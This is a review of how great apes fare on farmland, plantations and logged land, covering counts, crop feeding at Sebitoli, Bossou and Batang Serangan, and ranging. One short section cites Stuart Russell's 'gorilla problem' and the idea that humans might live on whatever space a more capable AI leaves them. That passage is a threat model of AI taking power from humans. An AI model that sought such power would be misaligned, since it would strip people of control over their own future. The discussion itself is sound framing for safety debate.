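# Great apes on farmland and plantations, and whether their survival is a model for humans beside advanced AI

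## Apes that live among people

Great apes are the closest living relatives of humans. The seven species are the chimpanzee, the bonobo, two gorillas and three orangutans, and all but the orangutans are African. Mitani, Abwe and colleagues report in *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes to policy* that all seven are still declining. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rates each one Endangered or Critically Endangered, the two highest risk categories for species that survive in the wild. National laws protect great apes in all 23 countries where they live, but much of their range is now human-modified landscape. This is land changed by farming, plantations, logging, roads or settlement, where some wild habitat may remain. Most of what researchers know about apes on such land comes from chimpanzees and orangutans, because bonobos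 and gorillas have been studied even less outside reserves.

### Chimpanzees and orangutans

Chimpanzees live in the forests and wooded savannas of equatorial Africa, in communities that split into smaller parties to look for food. The IUCN lists the species as Endangered and one of its four subspecies, the western chimpanzee, as Critically Endangered. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* puts the western population at about 52,800. About 33,140 of them, nearly two-thirds, live in Guinea. The subspecies has disappeared from three of the eleven countries where it once lived.

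Orangutans spend most of their lives in trees, often alone, on the South-East Asian islands of Borneo and Sumatra. The Bornean orangutan is the most numerous of the three species. *Pongo pygmaeus (Bornean Orangutan)*, the IUCN assessment by Ancrenaz, Gumal and colleagues (2016), describes it as a specialist of lowland forest that seldom lives above 500 metres. Oil palm growers want much the same land. The Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans live in northern Sumatra, and taxonomists recognised the Tapanuli as a separate species only in 2017. *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, by Hadi, Siregar and colleagues, estimates that there are 11,694 Sumatran and 716 Tapanuli orangutans. All three species are Critically Endangered.

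The fieldwork for those two Sumatran counts ran from 2021 to 2023, so the Tapanuli figure predates a storm in November 2025. In *Extreme rainfall further endangers the world's rarest great ape*, Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues (2026) estimate that landslides during the storm killed about 58 animals (range 18 to 120) in the largest of the three forest blocks where the species survives. They overlaid a satellite map of the landslide scars on a map of orangutan density and assumed that every animal inside a scar died. The media have reported one body.

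Losses on that scale matter because apes replace themselves slowly. *Continuous and prolonged breastfeeding in wild Bornean orangutans verified with fecal proteomics* gives the usual gap between births for a wild orangutan as 7.6 years, give or take two, and Meijaard and colleagues give six to nine. The gap is long largely because infants suckle until they are six or seven, and breastfeeding suppresses the mother's fertility. *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* reports that Sumatran mothers wean their young a year or two later than Bornean ones and also start breeding later. Chimpanzee infants suckle for four or five years. Since pregnancy adds about eight months, births to a chimpanzee mother whose infant survives are usually five or six years apart.

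*Learning to Be an Orangutan* reports that females first give birth at 14.8 years on average, that 94% of females survive to their first birth, and that 91% of infants survive. On this schedule, a female bears her fourth infant at about 37, and on average two of the four are sons. That is enough to sustain a population in which adults seldom die, but it leaves little margin for losing even a few extra adult females.

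### How many apes, and how many people

*Apes and agriculture* (2023), a review of research on farming within ape ranges, puts the number of wild great apes at 750,000 to 1,250,000 and the number of people living in the same ranges at about 97 million, or 77 to 129 people for each ape. This ratio is an average over whole ranges, and many of those people will never meet an ape. The population of the Democratic Republic of the Congo grows by 2.9% a year, which could double the number of people living alongside apes there in about 25 years. In 2020, 21% of people in sub-Saharan Africa did not get enough to eat, so the pressure to clear new fields will not ease soon.

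The half-million gap between the low and the high estimate owes something to the way surveyors count apes. Apes are hard to see in forest, but they build nests to sleep in, so surveyors often walk straight lines through the trees, count nests and convert the result into animals. For orangutans Hadi and colleagues use this formula:

apes per km² = nests per km² ÷ (*p* × *r* × *t*)

Here *p* is the share of animals that build nests (0.89), *r* is the number of nests each builds per day (1.8), and *t* is the number of days before a nest decays. The uncertainty is mostly in *t*. Hadi and colleagues used about 143 days for forest at elevations between 300 and 1,000 metres and about 285 days for peat swamp, but an earlier study at Batang Toru, the home of the Tapanuli orangutan, measured 501.5 days. A thousand standing nests represent 4.4 orangutans at the shortest of these values and 1.2 at the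 longest. Hadi and colleagues did not apply the Batang Toru value broadly because they wanted to match the method of the previous survey. That is sensible for measuring change between the two surveys, but if nests at Batang Toru really last that long, the estimate of 716 is too high.

### Inside and outside reserves

According to *Apes and agriculture*, 83% of West Africa's chimpanzees live outside protected areas, as do about 80% of central chimpanzees and western gorillas in Central Africa and about half of the orangutans in Indonesian Borneo.

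Other published shares differ from these, sometimes by a lot. *Apes in the Anthropocene*, an older review by Hockings, McLennan and colleagues, gave 45 to 81% for West African chimpanzees, a wide range that probably reflects patchy counts at the time. The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as protected. *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* reports that about 75% of the chimpanzees in this part of western Tanzania live outside national parks, but the land outside the parks has a mixture of legal statuses, so some of those chimpanzees have weaker protection. Hockings and colleagues also wrote that over 80% of orangutans live in "multiple-use forests (protected or not)" and in ecosystems that people have transformed. That figure classifies land by use rather than legal status, so it isn't comparable with the "about half" for Indonesian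 Borneo.

The common claim that most apes live outside reserves holds for chimpanzees in West and Central Africa but is false for orangutans on Sumatra, where Hadi and colleagues found 82% inside formally protected areas and only 2,204 animals on land with no conservation status. In Indonesian Borneo, roughly half of orangutans live outside reserves.

None of these percentages measures the share of apes living on farmland, because chimpanzees outside reserves may live in remote, uncleared forest, and those inside national parks may live near villages and rice fields.

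### Three kinds of altered land

Over much of the chimpanzee's range, the land people have altered is forest-farm mosaic, a patchwork of smallholders' fields, villages, fallow land and strips of forest. The fields are typically under 0.64 hectares, a little less than a football pitch, and grow mainly maize, rice, cassava and millet, largely for the farmers' own households. In Sierra Leone, according to *Factors influencing wild chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes verus) relative abundance*, the dominant vegetation is increasingly "farm-bush", the scrub that grows after farmers cut and burn a plot and move on. Apes in a mosaic are surrounded by people on foot, and the food available to them changes with the season and with each farmer's choices.

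Plantations are large areas of a single crop, such as oil palm or acacia, that companies usually run. They matter most on Borneo and Sumatra, where large growers dominate oil palm. Because palms stand for decades, the remaining wild habitat is mostly forest fragments, patches that planted land cuts off from other forest. Oil palm has drawn most of the press attention, and *Apes and agriculture* points out that other crops have had relatively little scrutiny, though in Africa apes lose habitat mainly to small fields of food crops.

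Logged forest is forest from which people have taken timber. It has no crops and may look intact from a distance, but its canopy has gaps. An orangutan that meets a gap has to climb down and up again, and Meijaard and colleagues rank vertical climbing among the most energy-intensive ways for a primate to move. Mitani and colleagues stress that logging also opens remote country to hunters who supply meat to the cities. In practice the three kinds of land are intermixed, and a single orangutan in Malaysian Borneo may feed in logged forest and among oil palms in the same week.

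Where people hunt apes, the apes fear and avoid them, and Hockings and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to study the apes' behaviour in detail. The long-running studies of farmland apes therefore come overwhelmingly from places where people do not usually kill apes for food. Their results describe how apes fare on farmland under fairly favourable conditions.

### Persistence, viability and coexistence

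People say that apes "survive" on farmland and may mean any of several things by it.

Persistence means only that apes are still present in a place, whatever the trend in their numbers. In the late 1980s, for example, a researcher noted that chimpanzees frequented cultivated areas across all of Sierra Leone, and they still live among farms there. Researchers attribute such persistence mostly to religious and cultural taboos against harming apes, nutritious crops, and half-wild oil palms that provide both food and nest sites. Mitani and colleagues think that orangutans have lived for thousands of years in landscapes altered by humans, though under lighter pressure than today's. But persistence is weak evidence about a group's future, because apes live long and the adults may keep feeding and nesting for decades after the group has stopped replacing itself.

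A viable population is one with a high estimated chance of lasting for a stated period, such as 100 years. The estimate depends on births, deaths and movement between groups, so a population can be present without being viable. Tapanuli orangutans, for example, are present in all three of their forest blocks, but Meijaard and colleagues cite modelling in which sustained extra losses of more than 1% a year lead to extinction. In a population of 716, that is about seven animals a year. Hockings and colleagues thought it unlikely that extensively farmed land could sustain viable ape populations in the long term. They also noted that nobody had yet compared birth, death and migration rates across sites with different degrees of disturbance, so they based this judgement on general biology rather than measurements.

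Coexistence means not only that the apes survive but that people and apes share land with risks both can bear over the long term. The oil palm country of Malaysian Borneo partly meets this definition. People there are generally unconcerned about orangutans or the crops they eat, and the orangutans are generally safe, but it remains unclear whether their scattered groups are viable over the long term. At Lopé in Gabon, humans, chimpanzees and gorillas have lived in the same area for at least 60,000 years, probably competing for fruit and honey, but for nearly all of that time the people were hunter-gatherers.

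### Five places

A handful of field sites supply much of the detailed evidence on apes beside farms and plantations.

- Bossou, in Guinea, has a small community of chimpanzees that live in forest fragments amid farmland and cross roads daily.
- At Bulindi, in western Uganda, chimpanzees live among village farms, eat crops and sometimes nest in planted eucalyptus, and farmers often harass them.
- Sebitoli lies in the north of Kibale National Park, Uganda, where the chimpanzees' forest meets fields of maize.
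- Cantanhez, in southern Guinea-Bissau, is a national park with farming villages inside it, and one of four parks that *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* maps across the country's chimpanzee range.
- Kinabatangan is a river floodplain in Sabah, Malaysian Borneo, where orangutans live in forest fragments between oil palm estates.

### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. He calls this the "gorilla problem". Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and gorillas now have "essentially no future" except the one humans allow them (quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book).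 In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that once they build more intelligent systems, they will have to retain power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Some people reply that humans could lose supremacy and still survive on whatever space and resources a more capable AI left unused, much as some animals live beside humans. Apes on farmland are a natural source of evidence on this reply. The questions are whether their populations there can last, how living there harms them, and how far they depend on their human neighbours' willingness to leave them alone.

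## Crop feeding observed in the field

Apes that live among farms eat some of the crops, a behavior biologists call crop feeding. Many researchers still use the older term, crop raiding, which reflects the farmer's point of view. How much apes rely on crops affects whether they can survive among people. A group that cannot feed itself on wild plants has to keep entering fields however dangerous they become, but a group that eats crops only as a supplement could in principle live without them.

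### How researchers record it

The fullest records come from following habituated apes, which have grown used to people through months or years of contact. An observer follows one animal, if possible from when it leaves its night nest until it settles in the next, and notes what it eats and for how long. This method gives the best measure of how much of the diet comes from crops, but observers miss feeding after dark and in fields they will not enter. At Sebitoli, in Uganda, field assistants turn back when a chimpanzee nears the forest edge, because they don't want the animals to learn that fields are safe with a human escort.

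Camera traps, which start recording when something moves in front of them, work at night and need no observer. Each one covers a single spot, so it misses apes that enter a field by another route. Tall maize also blocks its view, and its infrared night pictures are often too poor for researchers to tell one ape from another.

Researchers also look for feeding traces, such as gnawed cobs, fruit litter and stripped bark, and search dung for seeds and skins. Traces rarely show how many apes fed. Dung analysis overestimates how much fruit apes eat, because the remains of leaves and pith (the soft inside of a stem) are seldom recognisable to the naked eye. Farmers' accounts are another source and are often accurate, although a farmer may blame the wrong animal or exaggerate in the hope of compensation.

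### What chimpanzees take

In *From Forest to Farm*, Hockings and McLennan (2012) collected the records they could find of wild chimpanzees eating particular crops. Their 33 sources date from 1931 to 2011 and cover 27 sites in ten countries, counting three nationwide surveys as sites. They treated a food as confirmed only if researchers had watched chimpanzees eat it or had found it in dung or feeding traces. By that standard, chimpanzees eat 24 kinds of crop. Farmers' reports and records that give no method bring the total to 36. The count leaves out oil palm and a few other plants that grow mostly wild in Africa.

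Fruit makes up 16 of the 34 confirmed plant parts, and pith comes next. Hockings and McLennan compared this with wild diets at ten sites and found that the parts of plants rank in much the same order in both (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Chimpanzees are ripe-fruit specialists in the forest and remain so on farms. These are the crops with records from at least a quarter of the sites:

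| Crop | Part eaten | Confirmed sites | Sites including unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | fruit | 10 | 12 |
| Banana | fruit, pith | 8 | 16 |
| Sugarcane | pith | 8 | 13 |
| Papaya | fruit | 7 | 11 |
| Maize | cob, pith | 6 | 12 |
| Cocoa | fruit | 3 | 7 |

Which crops chimpanzees eat depends only partly on what farmers plant nearby. Farmers grow cassava in all 21 countries that have chimpanzees, yet researchers had confirmed chimpanzees eating it at only two sites. However, in the cocoa belt of Côte d'Ivoire, a survey recorded chimpanzee damage to cocoa at 35% of the 125 villages with chimpanzees nearby. In neighbouring Guinea, where cocoa is less common, a similar survey recorded damage to oranges at 32% of 74 sites and none to cocoa.

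No one had confirmed chimpanzees eating both the cob and the stem of maize at any single site, so Hockings and McLennan wondered whether communities have different feeding traditions. Two years later a camera at Sebitoli filmed a chimpanzee eating both, so the apparent difference between sites was at least partly due to gaps in the records. Diets also change. According to *My studies of primates*, a field researcher's memoir, one community at Mahale in Tanzania began eating guava, mango and lemon only in the 1980s. Hockings and colleagues, in the review *Apes in the Anthropocene*, report that chimpanzees start with fruit and over time add roots and staple crops. Chimpanzees that ignore a crop today may therefore be eating it in ten years.

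The number of crops chimpanzees eat varies widely between sites. The median site has one confirmed crop, with a range from none to 14. Including unconfirmed records, the median is three and the range is 1 to 26. Bossou in Guinea and Bulindi in Uganda have the longest lists. Both are forest-farm mosaics where chimpanzees constantly encounter crops, but researchers there also set out to list the crops, while some researchers elsewhere may have left crops out of their notes as an "unnatural" food. At each of the four sites deep inside uncleared forest, chimpanzees are recorded eating only one crop, in some cases probably from trees that had gone wild. The number of crops did not differ significantly between sites bordering farmland and sites in the middle of it. On the confirmed records alone, exposure to farming had no significant effect on the number of crops, so the finding that more exposed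 chimpanzees eat more kinds rests partly on what farmers told interviewers.

A large limitation of the review, due to its source material, is that it counts kinds of food and not amounts, so a crop that chimpanzees tried once counts as much as one they eat every day. Data on amounts have to come from studies of single communities.

### Night visits to the maize at Sebitoli

For *Wild Chimpanzees on the Edge* (2014), Krief, Cibot and colleagues set up a camera at Sebitoli, in Kibale National Park, where about 80 chimpanzees lived. Local people and primatologists had thought that the park's chimpanzees seldom took crops. Krief and colleagues suspected that the animals were just good at avoiding notice, and predicted that they would behave as if in danger, coming rarely and quietly in small parties of mostly adult males, perhaps by moonlight.

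The field covered about 1.8 hectares along the park boundary. The Uganda Wildlife Authority had dug a trench two metres wide and two metres deep to keep elephants out, but a fallen trunk 11 centimetres thick bridged it, and maize remains kept piling up beside the trunk. A guard slept in a hut in the field, 35 metres from the trench. The team kept a camera on the forest side, facing the trunk, from 5 to 24 February 2013, when the maize was ripe.

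The camera filmed chimpanzees in 120 clips of 30 seconds. Krief and colleagues sorted these into 14 visits, counting a new visit whenever at least three hours had passed without a clip. The visits fell on seven of the 20 days. Contrary to the prediction of small parties, the parties ranged from 3 to 17 animals and typically had about eight, against a median of three when the same community fed in the forest. The real difference is probably somewhat smaller. Krief and colleagues call their figure of 8.2 a median, but the median of 14 whole numbers cannot be 8.2. It is presumably a mean, which a few large parties would pull upwards.

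The prediction about males was also wrong. The mix of ages and sexes matched that of ordinary feeding parties, and females went in first on five of the seven visits where the researchers could tell who led. Three mothers came with infants clinging to them. Of the animals that crossed the trunk, one had a broken leg and two were missing a foot.

Individual chimpanzees stayed for an average of 40 minutes across the 25 visits in which the camera recorded the same identifiable animal entering and leaving. Stays ranged from two minutes to almost two and a half hours. Krief and colleagues write that night visits lasted twice as long as day visits, but the medians they print, 1.120 at night and 0.208 by day with no unit, imply a wider gap. The samples are small, with seven night visits and ten day visits.

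The night visits were surprising because chimpanzees sleep in tree nests from about dusk, and earlier reports of night-time activity came mainly from moonlit nights. At Sebitoli, 41% of the clips were recorded between sunset and midnight, and 19 clips were recorded more than an hour after sunset, in full darkness. All the night visits fell around the new moon or the quarters, perhaps because chimpanzees choose dark nights so that guards cannot see them. But the camera ran for less than one lunar cycle, and Krief and colleagues concede that the maize may simply have ripened at that point in the month and might not have lasted until the full moon.

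Before entering the field, the chimpanzees often stopped to look. The clips show 25 cases of an animal standing still on all fours for more than five seconds, seven of one standing up on two legs, and two of one climbing a eucalyptus to scan the field. Some scratched themselves roughly or passed loose dung, both of which primatologists read as signs of anxiety. Dogs barked at or chased them in three clips. In another, the guard ran at them and threw a branch at a maimed female. Twenty-two times a chimpanzee carried maize back to the forest, once with six ears in its mouth, its hand and the crook of its arm.

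All five measures of vigilance and anxiety that Krief and colleagues compared were less frequent per minute of film at night. The chimpanzees crossed without hesitating, more often swinging beneath the trunk than walking along it, and when dogs barked they came back unhurriedly. Infrared film may miss some scratching, but it would show an animal sitting on the trunk for a minute before going in. The simplest explanation is that the chimpanzees knew when the danger was lower. They rarely called loudly, but they greeted each other with grunts at the trench, and one pair mated there.

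Krief and colleagues take the night visits as proof of rapid adaptation. They point out that leopards would have made such visits dangerous a century ago but are now too rare in Kibale to pose a threat. Loggers also damaged about half the trees in the chimpanzees' range in the 1960s and 1970s, and the thinner canopy lets in more light. But twenty days of observation at one field cannot show when the visits began or how often they happen.

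### Three years of following chimpanzees at Sebitoli

Couturier, Bortolamiol and colleagues (2022), in *All-You-Can-Eat*, tested the hypothesis that chimpanzees eat less wild fruit, travel less and rest more in maize season. From January 2016 to January 2019, field assistants followed one chimpanzee at a time, from nest to nest where they could. They completed 640 follows of 27 chimpanzees, totaling 3,407 hours. The main analysis uses the 206 follows that lasted six hours or longer, which cover 20 chimpanzees.

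Each month the team also scored the fruit on 445 trees of 46 species that chimpanzees eat, and used information from farmers, cameras and checks of 72 gardens to determine whether there was edible maize at the forest edge. There was in 22 of the 37 months.

The chimpanzees rested less in maize season and travelled more, the opposite of the prediction:

| Share of observed time | Maize season | Rest of the year |
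|---|---|---|
| Travelling | 32.6% | 26.2% |
| Resting | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Feeding in the forest | 25.8% | 25.2% |

The distance the apes covered per hour rose from 235 to 283 metres, just short of statistical significance, and the estimated energy they spent did not change. Their recorded travel time increased without a clear increase in distance, possibly because they walked more slowly or because the observers overestimated travel time on the steep, swampy ground. Wild fruit took up 82.7% of their feeding time, more than half of it figs, and this share was the same with or without maize.

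The evidence about these chimpanzees is good for their life in the forest but much weaker for their maize feeding. Couturier and colleagues call maize a "bonus treat", implying that it hardly matters to the chimpanzees. Observers saw a chimpanzee eat maize on only 7 of the 206 follows, but cameras and farmers suggested that visits were frequent in the same period. The follows stop at the forest edge and usually end around seven in the evening, when the earlier video study found chimpanzees crossing the trench.

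The energy estimates have the same gap, since they count 13 wild fruits but no maize. On 11 of 112 follows the chimpanzees appeared to burn more energy than they ate, and ten of those follows fell in maize season. This would fit with the chimpanzees eating maize unobserved, but eleven follows are too few to support a conclusion. The study does show that the chimpanzees kept eating wild fruit, and so spreading its seeds, while maize grew nearby. How much maize they ate remains unknown, and finding out is somewhat urgent because the maize carries pesticide residues and farmers on the western border have begun growing it all year.

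### Sharing papaya at Bossou

Crops have become part of social life among the chimpanzees of Bossou, a small community in Guinea. On 454 days between February 2003 and December 2005, Hockings, Humle and colleagues recorded every time one chimpanzee let another eat from food it was holding (*Chimpanzees Share Forbidden Fruit*, 2007). Leaving aside mothers feeding infants, they saw this 59 times. The food was a crop in 58 cases, and in the other a male gave fig leaves to his mother.

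The chimpanzees at Bossou shared papaya in 36 of the 58 shares, though papaya fruit made up only 16.5% of the crop feeding the team recorded over a year. Papaya is large and easy to break up, unlike most wild fruits at Bossou. The chimpanzees often took bananas but never shared them.

The group had 12 to 22 chimpanzees, and its three adult males took the most risks. They were more likely than the others to take crops in the village itself, far from the forest edge, and with people present. Taking crops made them nervous, and they scratched themselves roughly 1.16 times an hour when feeding on crops, compared with 0.25 times when feeding on wild food. They always carried the fruit back to the forest before sharing it. Of the 25 times that adult males shared crops with females, 23 involved females of reproductive age, and 14 of those 23 involved the same female.

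Hockings and colleagues suggest that a male who brings back a papaya from a village may be showing off, exchanging the fruit for a female's favour, or both. The second-ranking male shared with the favoured female more than the others did, providing 43% of her shares. He also had half of her consortships, in which a male and a female go off together so that he can mate without rivals, and received half of her grooming. The top-ranking male provided 14% of her shares and had 36% of her consortships. Nobody saw a male mate with a female straight after sharing, so if males are exchanging food for mating, the return is not immediate.

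Hockings and colleagues acknowledge that much of the pattern depends on one female and three males. A male might as easily share with a female because they already spend their days together. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a later review of research on ape and human cooperation, concludes that several explanations still fit the data and notes that chimpanzees share crops after at most 10% of raids, but share meat after nearly every hunt. The sharing itself is firmly established, though, and it gives farmland chimpanzees a reason other than hunger to enter fields.

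### Orangutans in fruit gardens

At Batang Serangan in North Sumatra, about 1,350 smallholdings lie among 2,784 hectares of degraded forest, surrounded by oil palm estates and villages. A small group of Sumatran orangutans has lived there for over 25 years, cut off from other groups. In *Raiders of the Lost Bark*, Campbell-Smith, Campbell-Smith and colleagues (2011) identified 16 of them and followed 13 on 398 days over two years.

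The orangutans spent 21% of their feeding time on crops, including the bark of planted trees as well as fruit. They preferred jackfruit and durian. Only 17% of their crop feeding took place in the morning. The rest was split evenly between afternoon and evening, after the farmers had gone back to villages five kilometres or more away.

The Batang Serangan orangutans' diet changed sharply between the two years. In the first, they spent 56% of their feeding time on fruit of all kinds and 22% on bark. In the second, when both wild and planted trees bore less fruit, bark rose to 44% and fruit fell to 35%. Bark made up a third of their diet over both years, compared with 1 to 3% at two primary forest sites in Sumatra. They also rested for 54% of the time and fed for 24%, roughly the reverse of Sumatran orangutans in primary forest. Campbell-Smith and colleagues suggest that high-energy fruit may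 let them fill up quickly, or that they may be saving energy on a poor diet, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

At Batang Serangan, females fed on crops more often than males, the reverse of Bossou. Campbell-Smith and colleagues attribute this to safety, since farmers there rarely retaliated and were usually absent. The same explanation fits Sebitoli, where mothers with infants joined in and darkness lowered the danger, and Bossou, where males made the daring visits in view of people. Three sites are not many, but it makes sense that adult males do more of the crop feeding where fields are more dangerous.

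### Orangutans in oil palm and acacia

Plantations offer much less variety. Ancrenaz, Oram and colleagues studied orangutans in the oil palm area around the Kinabatangan river in Malaysian Borneo (*Of Pongo, palms and perceptions*, 2014). The environmental news site Mongabay reported that they saw orangutans eating young palm shoots and taking ripe fruit from the palm or the ground (*Oil palm plantations cannot sustain orangutan populations in the long-term*, 2014). Much of the other evidence came from nests and half-eaten fruit, which show that orangutans use a plantation but not how much they eat there.

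Palm fruit may give orangutans little nourishment. According to Chester Zoo (2015), the field team at Kinabatangan found that orangutans did not fully digest most of the palm fruit they ate. The team also counted more than 300 plant species in the diet of forest orangutans. At Batang Serangan, *Apes in Space*, a companion study of the same group, found little feeding or ranging in the palm patches and concluded that they offered few benefits, if any. Even so, Campbell-Smith warns in Mongabay's *Forest patches amid agriculture are key to orangutan survival* (2021) that orangutans can wipe out the shoots of young palms, which can matter to growers.

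Companies in East Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, grow acacia, a fast-growing tree, for paper pulp on land that loggers and fires had already stripped. Few fruit trees remain there. In 2007 the companies reported frequent encounters with orangutans and heavy damage to young acacias. Meijaard, Albar and colleagues investigated, found many trees with their bark stripped, and watched one orangutan feeding on acacia. In *Unexpected Ecological Resilience in Bornean Orangutans* (2010), they suggest that the animals eat the cambium, the living layer under the bark, and probably the sap.

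Stripping the bark can kill the tree. The companies put the loss at 5 to 10% of each year's planting, and Meijaard and colleagues confirmed damage using company maps and visits to some of the areas. They could not say how much of the orangutans' food came from acacia, from leftover scrub or from the national park next door. Bark is normally a fallback food, which apes eat when they cannot get what they prefer. In *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species*, Wich, Gaveau and colleagues (2012) expected a diet mainly of bark to harm orangutans' health in the long run, but noted that this needed study. Seeing an orangutan eat in a plantation is therefore weak evidence that the plantation can feed it.

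### Hunger or better food

Apes may enter fields because they are hungry when wild fruit runs short, or because crops are better food, being sweet, large and all in one place. Restoring wild fruit trees should keep apes out of fields if hunger is the cause, but it may not help much if they prefer crops.

The evidence that hunger leads apes to eat crops comes mostly from chimpanzees in forest-farm mosaics. Hockings and colleagues report that chimpanzees at Bulindi become more willing to risk harmful encounters with people when wild fruit is scarce. The Bossou chimpanzees also eat more crops when wild fruit is short. They dig up cassava mainly in the afternoon, which Krief and colleagues interpret as a sign that they look for wild food first and turn to cassava when they fail to find it. The same researchers thought hunger might have played a part at Sebitoli, where wild fruit was moderately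 available during their 20-day study.

The best evidence that great apes eat crops by preference rather than from hunger comes from Sumatra. At Batang Serangan, orangutans fed on crops more when jackfruit and durian were ripe, but their crop feeding did not vary with the number of kinds of fruit available overall. They fed on crops on 106 days in the first year, when fruit was plentiful, and on 46 days in the second, when it was scarce. If hunger were driving them, they should have fed on crops more in the second year.

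Evidence from Sebitoli supports the same conclusion, with a reservation. Couturier and colleagues found that wild fruit was as plentiful in maize months as in other months, and they concluded that maize is not a fallback food. But farmers decide when the maize ripens, so the comparison shows only that maize season does not coincide with a lean season in the forest. Settling the matter would require testing whether chimpanzees visit the maize as often in good fruit months as in bad ones, and seven sightings are too few for that. The chimpanzees' diet is more persuasive evidence, because it suggests they were not short of food. Even in months when fruit was scarce, they were recorded eating only fruit in 44% of follows.

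It is not obvious why maize attracts chimpanzees. Krief and colleagues argued that it is more nutritious than wild fruit, with 19.2% carbohydrate against an average of 13.9% for 32 wild fruits in Kibale. Couturier and colleagues, using dry weights, found that it has about the same energy per gram as Sebitoli's wild fruit or less. Its advantage is the size of a cob, which has 130 to 179 grams of dry matter, compared with 0.2 to 7 grams for a fig. On those figures a cob holds roughly 360 to 800 kilocalories, several times the 86 that Krief and colleagues assumed. A chimpanzee in Kibale takes in about 1,200 to 3,300 kilocalories a day, so on the higher estimate a few cobs would provide most of a day's food.

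Why apes eat crops probably depends on the crop. They take sweet fruit whenever it is ripe and within reach, and turn to cassava and bark when they have little else to eat. Hunger also seems to affect how much danger they will accept, as at Bulindi. For Sebitoli, where the forest seems to supply enough food, Couturier and colleagues recommend separating the forest from the maize with crops that chimpanzees dislike. Hockings and McLennan had already doubted that such buffers would work, because chimpanzees will cross several hundred metres of farmland to reach a crop they want.

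### Which apes researchers get to watch

Hockings and colleagues note that hunted apes avoid people, so most of this evidence comes from places where people tolerate apes. The Batooro and Bakiga farmers around Sebitoli do not eat chimpanzees, although their snares maim many. Farmers in Batang Serangan rarely retaliate against orangutans.

The 2012 review has the same bias. It has the most records from Guinea and Uganda, with five sites each, and none for the chimpanzees of Nigeria and western Cameroon. Hockings and McLennan attribute this partly to where researchers have worked. They also note that people in Uganda, Tanzania and parts of Guinea do not traditionally hunt apes for meat, which lets chimpanzees remain as farms spread around them. Where hunting is heavy, chimpanzees that might have learned to eat crops beside a village are unlikely to survive there long enough for anyone to study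 them.

Direct observation depends on apes that tolerate people nearby, and it is hard to tell how this biases the record. Hunted apes may leave crops alone, or they may take them only at night, when the Sebitoli chimpanzees often feed on crops. Camera traps, feeding traces and dung could help show which, because they do not require an ape to tolerate a person nearby, but so far they have added little for chimpanzees. Of the 34 crop foods that Hockings and McLennan could confirm, 30 were confirmed by someone seeing a chimpanzee eat them.

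## Movement, nests and group life on modified land

To feed on crops, apes often have to cross a road or an open field by day and find a safe tree to sleep in at night. Researchers study these movements with the same sightings, traces and cameras that they use to record crop feeding, and they also map nests.

### How far farmland chimpanzees range

A group's home range is the area it normally uses for feeding, travelling and sleeping. Researchers usually measure it with the minimum convex polygon, the smallest shape without inward corners that encloses every recorded location. The polygon includes land the apes never enter, and one distant sighting can greatly enlarge it. Kernel methods, which draw the boundary according to how densely the locations cluster, usually give smaller areas. *A comparison of methods to determine chimpanzee home-range size* lists the range of the Taï South community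 in Côte d'Ivoire as 26.5 km² by polygon and 9.5 km² by kernel. The ranges of different groups are therefore comparable only when measured by the same method.

In *Surviving at the extreme*, McLennan, Hintz and colleagues (2021) asked whether farmland restricts chimpanzees' movements. They studied the Wagaisa chimpanzees in Uganda, which live among many people and fast-growing farms and roads, with very little forest left. From March to May 2018 they mapped sightings and indirect signs of the chimpanzees, then checked the map against monitoring that ran until December 2019. The mapped area covered at least 43 km², and they found no evidence that anything was limiting the chimpanzees' movements.

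That is larger than the polygon of any forest community in the table below. The Bulindi figures come from *Running the Risk* (Tellier, Druelle and colleagues, 2025) and may be based on a different method. The figures for Caiquene–Cadique, a community at Cantanhez, come from *Chimpanzees balance resources and risk in an anthropogenic landscape of fear* (Bersacola, Hill and Hockings, 2021).

| Community | Land | Chimpanzees | Home range (km²) | Chimpanzees per km² |
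|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budongo, Uganda | forest | 46 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Ngogo, Uganda | forest | 143 | 27.7 | 5.2 |
| Caiquene–Cadique | mosaic | at least 48 | 14.5 | 3.3 |
| Taï South, Côte d'Ivoire | forest | 63 | 26.5 | 2.4 |
| Taï North, Côte d'Ivoire | forest | 35 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| Bulindi, Uganda | mosaic | 20 to 22 | 20 | about 1 |
| Taï Middle, Côte d'Ivoire | forest | 11 | 12.1 | 0.9 |

The Wagaisa figure is probably too low, because a chimpanzee group is unlikely to use all its land in three months. At Mahale in Tanzania, one community took five years to cover 80% of the area it used over sixteen years.

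A wide range isn't necessarily a good sign, though. The parts that the Wagaisa chimpanzees used most were eucalyptus plantations and scattered forest remnants of 5 to 20 acres (2 to 8 hectares). A group whose trees stand in small patches far apart has to travel a long way to visit them all. The 43 km² range therefore shows that the chimpanzees can still get about, but not how well they eat. The table doesn't settle the matter either, because the most thinly spread community in it is a tiny one in the Taï forest.

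The longer record from Bulindi shows some of what the chimpanzees there have had to adjust to. Between 2006 and 2014, farmers cleared about 80% of the forest, and the main fragments the chimpanzees used shrank from about 122 hectares to 26, which is a little over 1% of their present range. They now travel and feed on farmland more than they used to, in a district with more than 150 people per square kilometre.

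### Food against the risk of meeting people

Each day, a group has to decide how close to people to go within its range. Bersacola and colleagues studied this using the "landscape of fear", an idea from research on predators and prey, in which animals learn where danger lies and weigh it against food when they choose where to feed, travel and rest. At Caiquene–Cadique the danger is people, who sometimes kill chimpanzees for taking crops, though they don't hunt them for food.

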